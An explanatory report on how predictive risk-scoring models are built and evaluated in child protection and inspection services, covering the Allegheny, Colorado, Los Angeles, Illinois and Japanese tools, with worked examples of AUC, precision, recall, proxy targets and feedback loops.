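Chicago avoided a serious gap in its data because its inspectors eventually visit every restaurant. A council that inspects only the premises at the top of a list learns nothing about the rest, and its next model is trained only on premises that the previous model ranked highly. Some London boroughs started with a similar gap because they inspected only after tip-offs, so most of the HMOs they knew about were ones that somebody had reported. A model trained on those records may find HMOs similar to the reported ones and miss those whose tenants are afraid to complain.

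Complaints also reflect the prejudices of the people who make them. Kannan and colleagues cite research finding that residents of another part of the United States were more likely to report illness from restaurants serving Asian food than from those serving American food. Chicago left complaint-led inspections out of its training data for this reason, although it kept nearby sanitation complaints as a feature.

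Information from the public can still be useful. Chicago also tried FINDER, a system that looked for signs of food poisoning in Google users' searches and location data. Inspectors found violations at 52% of the places it flagged, compared with 23% on routine visits. But FINDER led to only 132 inspections, against 9,495 routine ones, and it works only after people have fallen ill.

### Random visits as a check

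A council can find many of these errors by choosing some of its visits at random. Suppose it has 1,000 premises and enough staff for 150 visits. It sends inspectors to the 100 premises with the highest scores and to 50 chosen at random from the other 900. They find serious violations at 40 of the first group and 5 of the second. The model's precision is 40%, which the council would have known without the random visits, but those visits also let it estimate recall. If a tenth of the 900 lower-scoring premises have violations, that makes about 90, and the model's recall is 40 out of 130, or 31%. The estimate is rough, because with only 50 random visits the true number among the 900 could plausibly be anywhere from 30 to 200. Even so, the council now knows that many low-scoring premises may have serious violations.

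*Risk-based regulation for all* (2022) reports a consensus that neither random inspections nor trying to inspect everyone is a good option. Running a whole service on random inspections does waste visits, but keeping a small share of visits random wastes far fewer. If a council finds five violations in 50 random visits, and the next 50 places on its ranked list would have yielded ten, it has found five fewer violations but gained an estimate of what it is missing.

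Even with addresses chosen at random, the council would have to account for differences in inspectors' strictness by assigning inspectors by lot and, as Nesta intended, keeping them from knowing which list an address came from. If the most lenient inspectors made all 50 random visits, the unranked places would look cleaner than they are. In Chicago after 2015, leaving a random share of restaurants in the ordinary order would have shown how soon inspectors found violations without the model.

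Councils can seldom visit families chosen at random. They would have to visit people whom supervisors had screened out or nobody had reported, and random selection is not reasonable cause to suspect significant harm. A visit also might not settle whether a child is being harmed. An inspector can measure a fridge's temperature, but a social worker may spend an hour in a home where a child is being abused and see nothing wrong. Leaving some high-scoring families unvisited to see what happens to them could put children in danger. Councils therefore mostly lack data on outcomes for unvisited families.

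A council could instead draw a random sample of the referrals it screened out and ask a second supervisor to read them without seeing the score or the first decision. The supervisor might spot a warning that a colleague overlooked, but could not find harm that nobody recorded.

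## How a case file becomes a score, and what the score predicts

Councils cannot visit families at random, so designers of child protection models have to work from records of the families staff chose to visit. The best-documented recent example is a tool that a large Colorado county with its own child protection agency tested between November 2020 and March 2022. Rhema Vaithianathan and colleagues at the Centre for Social Data Analytics, a university research group in New Zealand, designed it after building its forerunner, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which Allegheny County has used since August 2016.

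Grimon and Mills describe the Colorado tool in *Better Together?* (2026). They ran the trial themselves, as part of a research programme that Vaithianathan helps to lead. Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues describe the second version of their own Allegheny design in *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019).

### The table of past referrals

Both designs start from a table in which each row is one child in one past referral, so a report about three siblings makes three rows. The Colorado table has about 500,000 rows, from referrals made between 2010 and 2014 in the county and elsewhere in the state. Several hundred columns hold features, such as the household's past dealings with child protection, some social services records and basic demographics (but not race, ethnicity or disability). The last column holds the target, which is 1 if the child entered foster care within two years of the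 referral and 0 if not.

Waiting two years for outcomes makes the training data old. Allegheny's second version went live in late 2018, but the newest referrals in its training data were from July 2014. Vaithianathan and colleagues dropped welfare benefit records and most mental health fields from this version because the county's current entries no longer meant the same as the old ones. If clinicians start using a diagnosis code differently, a weight fitted to its old use no longer applies.

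The Colorado features leave out the current allegation. The text of a new referral never reaches the state's servers, where the tool runs, so the score depends mainly on history, including what earlier callers alleged. In this county, the girl with the bruises would get the same score if her teacher had called about a missing winter coat instead.

Staff therefore have to combine the score with what the caller reports. Grimon and Mills give two examples of why the score alone cannot decide whether to investigate. State law requires an investigation when a caller clearly alleges sexual abuse, even if the child has no history and a low score. A child with a long history will probably score high, but staff should not investigate if the new allegation does not legally amount to abuse or neglect.

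Allegheny's first version also left out allegations. The designers added them to the second version, partly because call screeners had always relied on the allegation and might not trust a score without it.

### From features to a probability

The weighted sum described earlier can come out as any number, but a probability has to lie between 0 and 1. Logistic regression, the method behind both tools, converts one into the other:

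z = w₀ + (w₁ × x₁) + (w₂ × x₂) + … + (wₙ × xₙ)

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The sum has one new term, w₀, a starting value that is the same for every child. The result, p, is the estimated probability that the child will enter care within two years. When z is 0, p is 50%, and it approaches 0% as z falls and 100% as z rises.

Software chooses the weights by making this total as small as possible over all the rows:

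misfit + λ × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

The misfit measures how far the probabilities are from what happened. If the model gave a child a probability p of entering care, that child adds −ln(p) to the misfit if they entered care and −ln(1 − p) if they did not. Confident mistakes add the most. A child who entered care adds 0.1 if p was 90% and 4.6 if p was 1%.

The rest of the total is a penalty on large weights, called regularisation. Among several hundred features, a few will match past removals by chance. With the penalty, a feature gets a nonzero weight only if that weight reduces the misfit by more than it increases the penalty, and many weights end up at exactly zero. This version of the method, called LASSO, kept 126 of 451 candidate features in Allegheny. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. To choose it, analysts divide the training data into ten parts, fit the model on nine,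 check it on the tenth, and repeat until each part has been used for checking.

Suppose, using invented weights, that the starting value is −4, each earlier referral adds 0.3, a confirmed past investigation adds 0.8, and a sibling's earlier removal adds 1.5. The girl with the bruises has two earlier referrals and nothing else on file, so her z is −4 + 0.6 = −3.4, which gives a probability of about 3%. A boy with five earlier referrals, a confirmed investigation and a sibling who was removed has a z of −4 + 1.5 + 0.8 + 1.5 = −0.2, or about 45%. The Colorado county publishes the full list of candidate features, but it agreed with the designers not to disclose which ones LASSO kept.

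The designers considered more complicated methods for both tools. In Colorado they chose LASSO because it ran faster. In Allegheny the simpler method seems to have performed almost as well. *Prediction Learning Prevention in Child Welfare Part 2* (2020), a set of slides from APHSA, a US human services association, reports that 47.6% of the referrals the LASSO model flagged as high-risk in testing ended in removal. The figure was the same for a random forest, which combines hundreds of branching rules.

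### From a probability to a band

The tool converts the probability into a band from 1 to 20, and staff work with the band. Each band is meant to hold a twentieth of the children. The Colorado display gives the chance of removal within two years as under 0.5% for band 1, 14% for band 15 and 48% for band 20. The steps are very uneven, since the chance rises by about 14 percentage points from band 1 to band 15 and by another 34 from band 15 to band 20. Even in the top band, slightly more than half of the children would not be removed in that time. Staff knew that the steps were uneven, but they appear to have discussed only the band in their meetings.

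The screen showed a band for every child in the referral, with the highest displayed most prominently. If three children were in bands 15, 16 and 17, staff saw a large 17. Nothing on the screen explained why a score was high or low. About 9% of calls had no score, because they came in the evening or were emergencies and staff acted before the overnight transfer of records that the tool needed.

Allegheny's second version used the same bands and also took the highest score among the children, but it gave instructions for both high and low scores. If the highest score was above 17 and the referral included a child aged 16 or under, the default was to investigate, and a supervisor who disagreed had to record why. If the highest score was below 11 and every child was at least 12, the screen recommended no investigation. Bands 18 to 20 should hold 15% of the children, yet 24% of referrals met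 the high-risk rule. One likely reason is that one high-scoring child is enough to flag everyone named in the call.

### What an AUC of 0.76 means

Designers usually summarise a model's performance with its AUC. This is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen child who later entered care than to a randomly chosen child who did not. Suppose two children with scores of 18 and 12 enter care, and three with scores of 15, 9 and 4 do not. Pairing each child who entered care with each child who did not gives six pairs. The child who entered care has the higher score in five of them, because 18 is higher than all three of the other scores and 12 is higher than two, so the AUC is five-sixths, or about 0.83. Guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect ranking would give 1.

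The Colorado model's AUC is 0.76, which means that if you pick one case with the predicted outcome and one without, the model scores the first higher about three times in four. Grimon and Mills compare this with 0.72 in Allegheny, citing an internal county report. They attribute the difference to Colorado's much larger training sample, which they say more than made up for having fewer kinds of data. But Vaithianathan and colleagues report 0.76 for the second version of Allegheny's tool, which would give the two tools the same AUC.

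An AUC can also be too high because the test was too easy. The designers first reported 0.77 to 0.78 for Allegheny's original version, then found that some of the children whose records they had set aside for testing had siblings in the training data. Siblings share a parent's history and often the same outcome, so the model was partly tested on families it had already been fitted to. For the second version, the designers kept all the children in a referral together, in either the training data or the test data.

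### Removal as a proxy for harm

The central objection to both tools is that they predict removal, while a child protection agency visits families to prevent harm to children. Removal is an administrative act by the agency's staff and a court, and it does not always coincide with harm. A child may suffer serious harm and never enter care, because nobody reports it, because a court refuses the removal, or because a visit leads to help that makes the home safe. Another child may enter care when a different caseworker would have supported the family at home. A high score therefore means that a family's records resemble those of families whose children the agency removed, which does not by itself show that the family needs a visit.

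The risk of future maltreatment cannot be observed directly, so designers have to use a proxy (Moon, Saxena and colleagues, 2024, *Beyond Predictive Algorithms in Child Welfare*). Vaithianathan and colleagues accept that there are "valid concerns" that models like theirs predict how the system will respond instead of what will happen to the child. Few models include anything about the people who make the decision. *A Human-Centered Review of the Algorithms used within the U.S. Child Welfare* (Saxena, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues, 2020) examined 50 publications and found two that used agency characteristics as predictors and one that used caseworker characteristics.

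Public descriptions of a tool can obscure what it predicts. Allegheny County's *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2019) correctly stated that the tool predicted foster care placement. The county's current web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes the score as the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm within two years", so a reader could easily take a high score as a direct measure of danger.

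The designers reply that removal is a better proxy than the alternatives. Grimon and Mills call it one of the firmer signs of severe concern in an agency's own records, although staff have some discretion over it. Allegheny's experience with another target supports the designers. The first version of its tool had two models, and call screeners saw the higher score. One model predicted removal, which required a court order. The other predicted whether a child whom staff had screened out would be reported again within two years, and anyone can make a report. The designers dropped the second model because a high score could simply reflect a custody dispute with repeated calls about the same issue. It also over-represented Black children, and it added nothing to the removal model when the designers compared scores with children's injuries.

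The designers also checked the scores against hospital records, which do not depend on what child protection staff decide. In Allegheny, the odds of a later hospital visit for any injury were 1.73 times as high for children in high-risk referrals as for other referred children. The odds ratio was 1.46 for injuries classed as abusive and 1.71 for suicide-related visits. In Colorado, Grimon and Mills combined six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment into an index of harm. Among children whose scores staff could not see, the index rose with the score.

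These checks show that the scores predict harm to some extent, but they are weaker evidence than the designers suggest. Vaithianathan and colleagues included cancer as a placebo outcome, since abuse does not cause it, and concluded that the tool picks out only children at risk of abuse-related injury. Across all children the odds ratio for cancer was 1.23, which could be due to chance. Among non-Black children it was 1.68, slightly above the same group's ratio for abusive injury (1.60). Some of the link between scores and hospital visits may therefore be unrelated to abuse.

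Moon and colleagues also warn that the agency probably steps in once it considers a family high-risk. Its help might prevent injuries and make the scores look less accurate than they are. But a caseworker might also send a child to a doctor, and the extra hospital visit could make the scores look more accurate. Grimon and Mills reduced this second effect by counting only hospital visits that took place at least 30 days after a child entered their trial.

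The argument from the target therefore shows that staff should treat the scores as moderately strong evidence about harm, to weigh against the information from the call, rather than dismiss them. Call screeners in Allegheny seem to have done something like this. *Rethinking "Risk" in Algorithmic Systems Through A Computational Narrative Analysis of Casenotes* (Saxena, Moon and colleagues, 2023) cites research that found that the screeners' aims did not match the tool's target, and that the screeners relied more on their own understanding of the family.

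### A target chosen because it was predictable

Allegheny's designers gave up a target partly because it was too far from harm. Galdon Clavell and Magaard's *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (July 2026) describes the opposite choice in a national childhood alert system that their organisation, Eticas, audited in 2019 and 2020. Confidentiality terms prevent them from naming the country, which they place only in the Southern Cone, the southern part of South America. The institutions that commissioned the audit received the report in March 2020 and never published it.

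The model uses data on 3.9 million children, with 280 variables from seven administrative sources, including the census, school records and criminal records. Every month it produces priority lists for local childhood offices in pilot areas, with alerts suggested for the 5% of children with the highest scores. Officials presented the score as a child's risk of having their rights violated, but the model's target was entry into a protection programme that separates the child from the family. The auditors found that this target was chosen from five candidates because the model could predict it best, not because it was closest to a violation of rights. They argue that the lists therefore direct caseworkers to children who resemble the agency's past cases and miss children in serious danger whom the agency has never dealt with.

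The model's AUC was 0.94, far above Colorado's 0.76. But the Colorado model ranks only children who have just been reported, while this one ranks children across the population, of whom only about 3 in 1,000 enter the programme. Most of the others have little in their records to suggest that they will, so it is fairly easy to rank them below the few who do. At the alert cut-off, the model flagged 73% of the children who were later separated from their families. A caseworker who knew only the AUC might wrongly assume that a child without an alert was safe.

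Moon and colleagues found an even wider gap in a small study at a US child welfare agency. A model based on one of the agency's standard questionnaires correctly predicted in 86.4% of cases whether children would return to their parents, but it identified only 16.7% of the cases in which they did not.

Outsiders cannot check the Latin American findings because the full report is still secret. Eticas had also publicly criticised the system before auditing it. However, the auditors had broad access to the data, and their main finding is about a documented design choice more than a disputed measurement. They recommended telling every user what the model predicts and quoting the 73% instead of the AUC. They do not know whether anyone followed this advice.

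### Families with no recorded outcome

Allegheny's table originally had 82,211 rows. For the second version, the designers used only 45,801 of them, 32,224 to fit the model and 13,577 to test it. They set aside the other 36,410 (44%) because staff had screened those children out. A referral can hardly lead to a removal if nobody visits, so the last column does not show what a visit would have led to. Entering a 0 for all these children would have trained the model to treat the kinds of families that staff tended to screen out as safe.

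Leaving them out creates a different problem. Allegheny County's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool, Frequently-Asked Questions* (2018) defines the score as the risk of placement within two years "if the referral is screened-in", but this risk can be estimated only from families whom staff chose to visit. Suppose staff used to visit families with no history only when the caller sounded alarmed. The training data would then contain only the alarming calls about such families, and the model would overestimate the risk when a routine call came in about one. The designers' test data had the same gap, so the AUC of 0.76 describes how well the model ranks children whom staff had already decided to investigate, although call screeners use it to rank all referred children.

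Hospital records fill part of this gap because they exist whether or not a caseworker visited. Allegheny's hospital check covered all 82,211 rows, and the Colorado trial also followed children whom staff had screened out. But a child who is hungry or left alone at night may never go to hospital.

The Latin American system had a more basic fault. Its developers trained and tested the model without children aged 16 and 17 or children with no information about their parents, yet the system scores both groups every month. The auditors also suspect that migrant children are missing from much of the data, because many have no national identity number. The model rated citizens high-risk at 1.62 times the rate of foreign children, although migrant children may well be in more danger.

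### How past contact raises later scores

Most of the Colorado model's predictive power comes from a household's earlier involvement with child protection. About 71% of the children in the trial had some such family history. This history can be a sign of real danger, but it also reflects how closely the family has been watched. Two families might treat their children identically, but one has a neighbour who phones the hotline whenever a child cries. With the invented weight of 0.3 per referral, three calls would multiply that family's predicted odds of removal by about 2.5 (e^0.9).

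This can become a feedback loop. A higher score makes a visit more likely, and the visit adds to the family's record, which raises the score the next time someone calls. If the visit leads to a removal, the removal becomes a 1 in the table when designers next retrain the model. In the Latin American system, children with a relative who had been through the protection agency were almost nine times as likely to get a high-risk prediction. Galdon Clavell and Magaard accept that part of this difference may reflect danger that runs in families. That part is hard to separate in the data from the effect of earlier attention.

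The loop is stronger if staff visit more often when the score is high. In the Colorado trial they did not, so the tool probably added little to the loop, although each new referral still lengthened a family's history. In Allegheny, where a score above 17 made investigation the default, the tool could add much more.

### High risk and high benefit

Even a model that predicted harm perfectly would not tell a council which families to visit first. A visit is worth making if it changes what happens:

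benefit = chance of harm without a visit − chance of harm with a visit

Suppose a council has time for one more visit and two families are waiting. The Reeds are in band 20. A social worker investigated them four months ago and already sees them every week. Their child has a 40% chance of serious harm over the next year, and another investigation would reduce it to 38%. The Shahs are in band 9, and nobody from the council has ever met them. Their child's chance of serious harm is 12%, but a visit would bring the father into treatment for his drinking and reduce it to 4%. Visiting 100 families like the Shahs would protect eight children from serious harm, compared with two for 100 families like the Reeds. The Shahs would therefore come first if the council ranked families by how much a visit would help, but a ranking by risk puts the Reeds ahead of them.

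If the Reeds' social worker had left and nobody had replaced her, a visit might reduce their child's risk from 40% to 25%, and in that case the family should come first. A visit can reduce risk by more when the risk is high, but it may not reduce it at all.

The Reeds' situation is common. In Colorado, 30% of the children with the highest score had been investigated in the year before the new referral, and many high-scoring children still had an open case. Injury-related hospital admissions fell when staff could see the scores, even though staff did not investigate more high-scoring children. Grimon and Mills suggest that staff took recent investigations and open cases into account. This explanation fits the trial's results, but the trial could not establish what staff were thinking.

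A council might ask for a model that directly predicts how much a family would benefit from a visit. To train one, designers would need to know what happens to each family both with and without a visit, but they can observe only one. Comparing visited families with unvisited ones is misleading, because staff visit the families they are most worried about. Allegheny's high-risk rule offers a partial solution. Families just above the cut-off are much like those just below it, but staff are under more pressure to visit them, so comparing what later happens to the two groups would give an estimate of the effect of visits. The estimate would apply only to families near the cut-off, so it would be of little use for a family in band 9.

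## False alarms and missed cases

The number of false alarms and missed cases a ranking produces depends partly on how good the model is and how rare the predicted event is. Severe harm to a child is rare enough that even a good model will be wrong about most of the families it flags.

### Ten severely harmed children in a thousand referrals

The council in the earlier example has 1,000 referrals and enough staff for 100 visits. Suppose that ten of the children will suffer severe harm within a year unless someone visits, and that a model ranks six of them in its top 100. Visiting 100 families at random would reach one of the ten on average, so the model does six times better than chance. Yet 94 of the 100 visits go to families where no severe harm was coming (a precision of 6%), and four of the ten children get no visit (a recall of 60%).

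A better model would miss fewer children but could reduce false alarms only slightly. Even a perfect model that put all ten children at the top of its list would produce 90 false alarms in 100 visits, because there are only ten such children.

The council can also change both figures by making more or fewer visits. The table uses invented numbers for the same model.

| Visits | Harmed children reached | False alarms | Missed cases | Precision | Recall |
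|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3 | 17 | 7 | 15% | 30% |
| 50 | 5 | 45 | 5 | 10% | 50% |
| 100 | 6 | 94 | 4 | 6% | 60% |
| 200 | 8 | 192 | 2 | 4% | 80% |
| 500 | 9 | 491 | 1 | 1.8% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 990 | 0 | 1% | 100% |

As staff work down the list, recall rises and precision falls. The first 20 visits reach three of the ten children, while the last 500 reach only one. Where to stop depends on how the council weighs a missed child against a needless visit. If it thinks reaching one more child is worth up to 60 extra visits, it should go on from 100 visits to 200, which reaches two more children at 50 visits each. It should not go on to 500, because reaching the next child would take 300 more visits. A council that can afford only 100 visits has in effect made this choice in setting its budget.

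Staff may still have been right to visit many of the families behind the 94 false alarms. If a child has a one-in-ten chance of severe harm, nine times out of ten the harm does not happen and the case counts as a false alarm. The child was still in real danger, and the council may well have had reasonable cause to enquire.

### Why a high accuracy rate can mean little

Suppliers and councils often quote a model's accuracy, the share of all cases it gets right. When the event is rare, a model can score well on this measure without flagging anyone. At 100 visits, the model in the example is wrong about 98 children (94 false alarms and four missed cases), so its accuracy is about 90%. A program that never flagged anyone would be wrong about only ten children, giving it an accuracy of 99%.

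The trade magazine Community Care reported that Somerset council in England was working with the Behavioural Insights Team, a research organisation that began as a UK government unit, on an algorithm to spot cases likely to recur. The council's papers gave it a "success rate of 95%". That figure alone doesn't show whether the algorithm is useful, because if one case in 20 recurs, a program that never predicts a recurrence is right 95% of the time. To judge the claim, a councillor would need to know how many of the recurring cases the algorithm found and how many of its flags were wrong.

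### Eight predictions in four English authorities

What Works for Children's Social Care, an English research centre, asked both questions about models it had built itself. Over 18 months it worked with four authorities, in the North West, the South West, the West Midlands and the South East, using three to seven years of data from each. CYP Now's *Machine learning in children's services* (2021) explains that the models predicted whether a case would later escalate, each time at a point when a social worker was deciding whether to intervene and how far.

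There were eight such predictions. One was whether a child whose referral had ended in no further action would be referred again within 12 months and then need statutory intervention. Another was whether a child would enter care between one and 12 months after an assessment. The researchers built four versions of each model, some with text from social workers' reports and some without. They trained some versions only on earlier records and had them predict later cases, as a model in daily use would.

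The researchers set their standard for success in advance at 65% precision, according to Community Care's *‘No evidence’ machine learning works well in children’s social care, study finds*. They deliberately set it low and would not have thought it high enough for real use. None of the models reached it. On average, six out of ten flags were wrong, and the models missed four out of five children who went on to have the predicted outcome. If 100 children in an authority had that outcome, a model with these average results would correctly flag 20 of them and wrongly flag 30 other children.

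These results look much better than the 6% precision in the worked example, but the researchers were predicting more common events. The missed cases are more worrying because a social worker might take the absence of a flag as reassurance. The researchers also warned that the models could discourage staff from intervening.

An earlier study by the Behavioural Insights Team reached a more favourable conclusion. It tried to predict which cases would escalate after staff had assessed them and closed them with no further action. According to Michael Sanders, in *We need to talk about machine learning*, machine learning did this better than traditional statistical techniques. Sanders had been the team's chief scientist before he became executive director of What Works for Children's Social Care, where he co-wrote the later study. He told Community Care that his views had changed with the evidence.

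The two findings are compatible, because a model can beat older statistical methods and still miss most of the children it is meant to find. The earlier work also covered a single borough, where adding text had helped a good deal. Across the four authorities, text improved some models and made others worse. Sanders thought social workers' writing probably changes as staff leave and working methods evolve, so a model fitted to old reports may be less accurate on new ones.

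Supporters of the technology pointed out the study's limits. ADCS, the association of England's directors of children's services, noted that the researchers had not tried to find out whether such models could ever work. Wajid Shafiq, the chief executive of Xantura, stressed that the disappointing models were What Works's own. Both points are fair, since a company with more data or better methods might do better. But Sanders answered that anyone who claims success should publish how well their models perform, and he offered his own code for others to improve. The study also compared the models with a fixed benchmark, so it does not show whether social workers would have predicted the same outcomes better.

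### Two models in Los Angeles

Los Angeles County's child protection agency has tried two models. The first, Project AURA, was a pilot it developed with the software company SAS and completed in October 2014. AURA scored children on the likelihood of a "tragic outcome". Michael Nash, a retired judge who headed the county's Office of Child Protection, presented the results to the county's elected supervisors in *Examination of Using Structured Decision Making and Predictive Analytics in Assessing Safety* (2017). He reported that AURA correctly identified 171 children at the highest risk and wrongly gave high scores to another 3,829. That is about 22 false alarms for each correct flag, or a precision of 4.3%.

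Nash objected that so many false alarms could overwhelm the agency. SAS also kept the workings of its system private, so nobody at the county could see how the variables affected a score. The agency dropped AURA.

NCCPR, a child welfare advocacy group, mocked the result as a "95 percent false positive rate" in *Los Angeles County quietly drops its first child welfare predictive analytics experiment* (2017). Roughly 95% of the flags were wrong, but statisticians use "false positive rate" to mean the share of unharmed children whom a model flags. In the worked example, 94% of the flags are wrong, yet the model flags only 94 of the 990 children who come to no severe harm, or 9.5%. Nash gives neither the number of children AURA scored nor the number it missed, so nobody can work out its false positive rate or its recall from his report, or tell how far it improved on chance.

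The county began using its second model in three offices in August 2021. *Los Angeles County Risk Stratification Model* (Putnam-Hornstein, Vaithianathan and colleagues, 2022) describes a LASSO model with 292 features that predicts whether a child will enter foster care within 24 months. Unlike the Colorado tool, it includes the current allegations. Hotline staff screen referrals without the model, which scores only those they pass on for investigation. When a referral falls in the top 10% and involves a child aged ten or under, a supervisor gets a notice to oversee the investigation more closely. A false alarm therefore takes some of a supervisor's time but does not cause a family to be investigated.

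In testing, 56.9% of the children in the top 10% entered care within two years, and that group contained 40.8% of all the children who did. Out of 1,000 investigated children, about 138 would enter care. The model would flag about 99 children, of whom 56 would enter care and 43 would not, and it would miss the other 82 who would enter care.

Most of the gap between the second model's precision of 57% and AURA's 4% could come from the choice of event. Flagged children entered care at about four times the average rate. A model that did equally well on an outcome affecting 1% of children would have a precision of about 4%. Nash does not give the frequency of AURA's "tragic outcome", but such outcomes are certainly much rarer than foster care. The second model's higher precision is therefore no evidence that it is better at finding children who will be killed or badly hurt. Its recall also somewhat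 overstates its usefulness, because about a third of the placements resulted from the investigation that the model was scoring, which left little time to prevent them.

The best evidence for the second model comes from an evaluation of its use by supervisors, which used data from August 2021 to December 2023. In July 2026 the developers published the main result in an addendum to their report, *Los Angeles County Risk Stratification Model* (Putnam-Hornstein, Vaithianathan and colleagues, 2026). The pilot offices had a statistically significant 23% reduction in deaths and near-deaths after high-risk investigations, compared with equally high-scoring investigations elsewhere in the county. Repeat referrals also fell among flagged children who stayed at home. *New Analysis of DCFS Data Shows Improvement in Safety*, from Los Angeles County DCFS, announced that the county would adopt the model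 permanently because of the evaluation. Los Angeles County (2024) published the same announcement in September 2024. By June 2026 all 19 of the county's regional offices had joined the scheme.

A fall of that size in children's deaths and near-deaths would be a major achievement, and it should be checked independently. Two of the model's designers co-wrote the addendum, and it does not give the number of deaths and near-deaths behind the percentage. The county compared whole offices, and the three that used the model may also have differed from the rest in staffing or management. The result also combines the effects of the ranking and the extra supervision that followed, and that supervision might have prevented some deaths however the county had chosen the cases.

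An AUC measures how often a model ranks a child who has the predicted outcome above a child who does not. In the addendum, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues mistakenly write that an AUC of 0.83 means the model classified 83% of test cases correctly. At the 10% cut-off, the model classifies about 88% of children correctly, while a program that flagged nobody would classify 86% correctly.

### A low score as a reason not to visit

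Since July 2025, Los Angeles has also used its second model at the bottom of the list, where missed cases matter more. If a referral scores in the lower half and meets several other conditions, the system suggests that staff consider closing it without an investigation. The conditions exclude, for example, allegations of physical or sexual abuse and families with an open case. Before deciding, staff read the hotline's notes, check records and may telephone people who know the family. In three offices, 378 of 2,005 investigations met the first version of the conditions between July and December 2025. Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues do not say how many referrals staff closed.

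All three offices reported that the system sometimes suggested closing a neglect referral when the hotline's notes described circumstances that plainly needed an investigation. These referrals typically involved families with little history on file, which gave them low scores. In an earlier review, staff read 40 low-scoring referrals about Black children in which the investigation had confirmed no allegation. They judged that the hotline had been right to screen them in because many of the families needed follow-up. Neither finding gives a rate of missed cases, but both suggest that the model wrongly treats a short record as evidence of a safe home.

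The county planned to monitor the scheme for three months from May 2026 and to link each flagged referral to any later reports about the same children. That should reveal some missed cases, but it will not identify children whom nobody reports again.

### Scores of 100% in Illinois

In May 2016, Illinois's state child welfare department bought a model called Rapid Safety Feedback from Eckerd, a Florida non-profit, and its commercial partner MindShare Technology. The fullest account comes from an advocacy newsletter, 17sog (2026), which relies on reporting by the Chicago Tribune. The model gave each child a score from 1 to 100, meant to represent the probability of death or serious injury. More than 4,100 children scored 90 or above, and 369 children under nine scored 100.

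If those numbers had been real probabilities, at least about 3,700 of the 4,100 children would have died or suffered serious injury, including all of the 369. 17sog reports no harm on anything like that scale. A model is well calibrated when events happen about as often as its probabilities imply, for example when about nine in ten of the children given a 90% risk come to harm.

A badly calibrated model can still be useful for triage, because a council only needs to rank its cases. Even if every score is ten times too high, the most endangered child can still come first. But Illinois's scores did not provide a workable ranking either. Staff could not tell which of the 369 children who scored 100% to see first, and 4,100 urgent alerts were too many to act on.

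The model also failed to rate as high-risk several children whose deaths made the news. Those deaths seem to have been a major reason for ending the programme. B.J. Walker, the department's director, stopped it in December 2017 because it was not reliably identifying the cases that mattered most. On their own, a few missed deaths are weak evidence against a ranking, since even the fairly good model in the worked example misses four children in ten. They were more damaging in Illinois because the model had also raised thousands of alarms. The Associated Press (2022) confirms that the state dropped the tool but gives no figures on its errors.

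### Japan's test against senior staff

Japan's national Children and Families Agency spent about 1 billion yen on a tool to help local child guidance centres decide whether to take a child into temporary custody. This means removing the child from home, normally for up to two months. *A look back at media coverage of AI for child abuse assessment* (Kishimoto and Kudo, 2025) describes the project. Developers trained the tool on about 5,000 records of abuse. Staff would enter whether each of 91 items applied, such as an injury to the child, and the tool would return scores from 0 to 100 for the need for custody and the risk of further abuse.

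Centres in ten local governments tried the prototype on 100 past cases, and their senior staff gave their impressions of the custody scores. They thought 13 scores were too high and 41 too low. In eight more cases, the tool gave a range too wide to use. The newspaper Yomiuri reported these 62 doubtful results in March 2025 as errors in 60% of cases.

An "error" here meant that senior staff disagreed with the score, not that a child had come to harm after a low score or had been safe despite a high one. The figure is therefore hardly comparable with the English finding that six in ten flags were wrong, although the two numbers are similar. Some of the disagreement may come from inconsistency among staff. In a December 2020 survey, almost all the centres said they used a paper risk assessment sheet, but only about a tenth of those took steps to limit variation between staff in their ratings.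 Still, three times as many scores seemed too low as too high, and a score that is too low could lead staff to leave a child in danger.

The agency's explanation centred on the 91 items, which let staff record that a child had an injury but not how serious or extensive it was. Agency officials said the list also lacked important signs, including weight loss. Yet staff already found the list too long, and outside experts thought it unrealistic to ask them to enter more. One expert also thought 5,000 records were too few to learn from because abuse cases vary so much.

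In late December 2024 the agency told an advisory committee it would postpone the release. The agency had concluded that staff were unlikely to use the tool and that its scores might lead them to make wrong decisions about a child's life. The tool was unrelated to the one in Mie prefecture that the press had linked to a girl's death in 2023. The agency now wants a version that learns from written case notes, which could show how bad an injury was. Text did not reliably help in the English tests, which is a reason for caution, though those tests predate today's language models.

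### Beating existing practice

Defenders of these models often reply that a ranking only has to be better than what staff do already. Two academics who reviewed the ethics of Los Angeles's second model reasoned this way. In a passage that Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues quote, they found no sign of ethical concerns "beyond those of prior practice" and noted that the county had used other risk assessments for years.

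The reply is logically right. If supervisors ranking the same 1,000 referrals would reach four of the ten severely harmed children in 100 visits, a model that reaches six is an improvement. It also produces slightly fewer false alarms, 94 compared with the supervisors' 96. But if the supervisors would reach seven, adopting the model would make things worse, even though it finds six times as many of these children as random selection would. Few councils know how many their staff would reach, which they need to know to make this comparison.

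Los Angeles has more evidence than most authorities about its existing practice. Its caseworkers, like others in California, use Structured Decision Making, a set of assessment forms that includes a risk rating from low to very high. Nash describes an analysis of children whom the county had investigated between 2012 and 2016 and who later died or suffered a serious incident. Of the 254 children who died and had a rating, 142 (56%) had been rated high or very high, so the rating missed 44%. The analysis covered only children who came to harm, so it does not show how many highly rated children did not. It therefore measures the rating's recall but not its precision. The AURA figures give only precision, so the county could not have used the two sets of results to decide which tool was better.

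Comparing published percentages can also mislead. In a California study from 2014, 13.4% of families with a very high rating had a child removed within 18 months, counting only removals that followed a new investigation. The figure for the top tenth in Los Angeles's second model is about four times as high, at 56.9%, but it also includes removals from the current investigation and covers 24 months. The two groups may also be very different shares of all cases.

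Existing practice also includes how staff use a form. Several Los Angeles caseworkers said they filled in the Structured Decision Making form after they had made up their minds, to document the decision. A model that outperforms the form on paper therefore does not necessarily outperform the caseworkers' own judgement.

A fair comparison between supervisors and the model would use the same referrals and the same number of visits. For some months, supervisors would choose their 100 cases as usual while the council stored the model's 100 without showing them to anyone. Analysts would later count how many severely harmed children each list contained. Only families that appeared on just one of the lists would affect the result.

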